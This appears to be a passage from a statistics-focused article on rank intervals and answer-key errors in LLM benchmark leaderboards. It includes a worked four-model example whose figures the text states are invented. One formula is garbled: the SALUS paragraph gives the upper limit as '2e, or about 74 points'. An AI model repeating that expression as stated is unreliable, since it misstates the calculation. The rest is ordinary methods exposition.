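The result also depends on what the analyst treats as a random draw. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) studied 15 models on 57 MMLU subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they counted all 570,000 combinations of question and wording as separate observations, the models were clearly distinguishable. When they treated the 57 subjects as the sample, the rank intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Someone who wants to know how the models would do on new subjects needs these wider intervals.

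*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (Neuhof and Benjamini, June 2026) takes this further with a two-level method for predicting a model's rank in a new subject of the same kind. The method first calculates a rank interval for each model in each subject, using paired tests and Holm's correction. It then sorts the lower and upper ends of a model's intervals separately, and takes a low value from the lower ends and a high value from the upper ends. With 47 subjects and the paper's settings, the resulting interval runs from the 12th of the sorted lower ends to the 36th of the upper ends. These settings guarantee only 45% coverage, so the model's rank in a new subject could often fall outside the interval.

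In the same work, Neuhof and Benjamini simulated leaderboards to compare intervals from pairwise tests with intervals from ordinary resampling. When some models were truly tied, the resampling intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for the intervals from pairwise tests. Neuhof and Benjamini count every rank in a tied group as a true rank, so an interval has to contain all of them. The 80% intervals for SWE-bench Verified show where the resampled ranks fell and are not designed to cover every tied rank. Corrected pairwise tests are a safer basis for claims about which model is better.

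Any of these guarantees can fail if someone keeps checking the results and stops when the ranking looks settled. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated six equally accurate models and checked the rankings 200 times as results arrived. Methods with a nominal error rate of 5% made at least one false claim in 30% to 51% of runs.

The alternative method uses an imaginary gambler for each ordered pair of models. The gambler starts with one unit and, on every item, bets a fixed share of their wealth that the first model will outscore the second. If the first model is not better, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method discards a ranking once the gamblers whose first model is not better under that ranking have an average wealth of 20 units. It reports only what all the remaining rankings have in common, and the evaluator can check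 the results after every item and stop at any time.

### Intervals that trust the key

All these intervals treat the answer key as correct. They show how much a ranking might change with other items, but not with other reference answers, so even a narrow interval doesn't rule out a different ranking under another version of the key. *RankShift* (2026) ranked 16 document-reading systems against several versions of the reference answers. In the most extreme case, changing both the format of the references and the rule for matching them reversed the order of 35.8% of pairs (95% interval 30.0% to 39.2%) and replaced three of the top five systems.

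Recording errors can also distort hospital rankings. According to *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data*, an error can prevent a register from linking a repeat operation to the first one. The register then counts the repeat as another first operation and misses the failure. In a simulation with published data on hip replacements, such errors could greatly change hospitals' ranks.

*SALUS* turns errors in the answer key into a margin for a whole leaderboard, the 5.09 points mentioned earlier. It estimates that 564 of BIRD's 1,534 items are faulty. Correcting one item can change the gap between two systems by at most 2/1,534. If each correction moves the gap by that amount in a random direction, the total change has a standard deviation of 2√564/1,534, or 3.10 points. Multiplying this by 1.645 gives the 5.09-point margin.

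*SALUS* calls the 3.10 points an upper bound because a correction will affect similar systems in similar ways. But the calculation also assumes that corrections favour each system about equally often. If one system has learned the annotators' habits, most corrections will count against it, and their effects will add up. The true upper limit on the change is 2e, or about 74 points. The margin also doesn't account for chance in which items the benchmark contains.

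### Adding the key to the resampling

Uncertainty about the key can enter the resampling directly:

1. Give each item a probability for each answer that might be right. For audited items, the experts' answer has a probability of 100%. For the rest, the probabilities come from the audit or from a latent class model.
2. If those probabilities depend on an estimated error rate, draw a value for the rate from its own margin of error and adjust them.
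3. Draw a right answer for every item.
4. Draw a new sample of items with replacement, keeping all the models' answers to an item together.
5. Mark every model against the drawn answers and rank them again.
6. Repeat several thousand times, recording the gaps and ranks.

Epidemiologists use a similar procedure, called probabilistic bias analysis, when medical records contain errors. In the version described in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, the analyst draws values for how well a record indicates a disease, calculates each patient's probability of having it, simulates who is ill, and repeats the process. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Webster and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to AI systems that identify skin conditions. They drew many plausible sets of diagnoses from several experts' opinions and found that treating one set as certain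 greatly overstated the systems' performance.

The posterior-weighted score described earlier gives partial credit instead of using draws. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, did something similar for medical images, using the share of annotators who chose each label. This changed which model came first on several chest X-ray tasks. Partial credit is enough to correct a score, but the analyst still needs repeated draws, or an equivalent formula, to compute the interval.

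### A worked leaderboard

Suppose four models answer 1,000 items, of which 100 are doubtful because a panel of other models favours a different answer from the one in the key. The results in the table are invented.

| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the other 900 items | 785 | 795 | 785 | 735 |
| Keyed answer on the 100 doubtful items | 85 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Alternative answer on the 100 doubtful items | 10 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
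| Score | 87.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |

Any two models are marked differently on 90 of the 900 items, and their answers to the doubtful items are unrelated. If the key is correct, P leads Q by 3.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 5.3, and would finish ahead in more than 99% of resamples. After Holm's correction for six comparisons, every gap is significant except the one between Q and R.

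Now suppose experts check 200 random items, including 20 of the doubtful ones. They find 12 wrong reference answers, all among those 20, where the alternative is right. The key is therefore right on an estimated 40% of doubtful items, with a standard error of 11 points. Applying this to the rest lowers P's estimated accuracy to 82.5% and raises Q's to 84.3%, while R and S stay where they were. P now trails Q by 1.8 points, with an interval from −4.8 to 1.2, and Q finishes ahead in about 88% of repetitions. (These figures use a normal approximation instead of an actual simulation.)

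Without an audit, the probability that the key is right on a doubtful item would have to come from a latent class model, and would depend on what that model assumes about shared mistakes. In the earlier example, it was 46% assuming shared mistakes and 2% assuming none. Repeating the draws doesn't correct a wrong probability. If the analyst enters 40% and the truth is 5%, every repetition contains roughly the same mistake.

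It is then better to repeat the analysis under each plausible assumption. *Exposure misclassification of self-reported vegetarian diet and its impact on health outcomes* does this for people who wrongly describe themselves as vegetarian, reporting results under three assumptions about the errors, including one in which the errors are unrelated to the health outcome. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* uses outside validation to narrow the range of possible answers.

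Suppose the plausible values for the leaderboard run from 5% to 60%. P's estimated accuracy then lies between 79.9% and 84.0%, its gap to Q between −4.6 and −0.2 points, and its lead over S between 1.9 and 6.0 points.

These ranges still have to be widened for sampling. Economists often use a method that Imbens and Manski published in 2004, which adds C standard errors at each end. In the formula given in *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (2025), C solves

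Φ(width/SE + C) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a range of zero width, C is the usual 1.96. For a wide range it falls to 1.645 because, as *Uniform Confidence Bands for Infinite-Dimensional Partially Identified Parameters* (2026) explains, the true value can then be missed at only one end. Here the gap between P and Q becomes −6.6 to 2.1 points, and P's lead over S becomes −0.1 to 8.2. Even P's lead over the last model is no longer certain.

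The three analyses give these rank intervals:

| Model | Key treated as correct | Key audited | No audit, range of assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| Q | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| R | 2–3 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| S | 4 | 4 | 3–4 |

All three treat the other 900 items as correctly keyed. The audit checked 180 of them and found no errors, which is still compatible with an error rate of about 1.6%. A fuller analysis would give these items a small probability of error too.

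### What a leaderboard entry should state

A reader can judge a rank only with information about both the sampling and the key. The entry for Model P might look like this:

| Information | Model P |
|---|---|
| Number of items | 1,000 |
| Runs | One answer per item |
| Score | 87.0% against the key, 82.5% after correction |
| Paired 95% intervals for P's lead, after correction | Over Q: −4.8 to 1.2 points; over R: −3.4 to 2.4; over S: 1.6 to 7.4 |
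| Rank interval | 1–3 of 4, corrected for six comparisons |
| Audited error rate of the key | 6.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.5% to 10.2% |
| How the auditors chose items | 200 at random from all 1,000 |
| Assumption about shared mistakes | The auditors do not share the models' mistakes; the models may share mistakes with one another |

The entry should include how the items were chosen, because a 6% error rate among items that one model failed would mean something quite different. The last row matters most when there has been no audit. It would then give the assumed range of 5% to 60%, and P's rank interval would be 1–4.
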